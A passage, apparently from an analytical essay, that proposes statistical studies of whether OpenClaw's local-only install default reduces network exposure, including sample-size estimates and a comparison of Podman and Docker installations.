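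The study would have to be large. If the true yearly rates of loss were 1.68% with advice and 0.72% with the default, about 2,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If extra access had raised the default group's rate to 1.36%, each group would need about 23,000. A project with hundreds of thousands of stars could plausibly recruit that many, although people who agree to share such data are probably not typical of those who chose OpenClaw for its privacy.

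A cheaper study could compare new Podman and Docker installations, because the developers switched the Podman script to local-only but kept "lan" in the Docker script. If exposure fell among new Podman installations but not among new Docker ones over the same weeks, the default would be the likely cause, since both groups were hearing the same advice. Scanners can't easily tell the two apart from outside, so this study too would need users willing to report how they installed the program.
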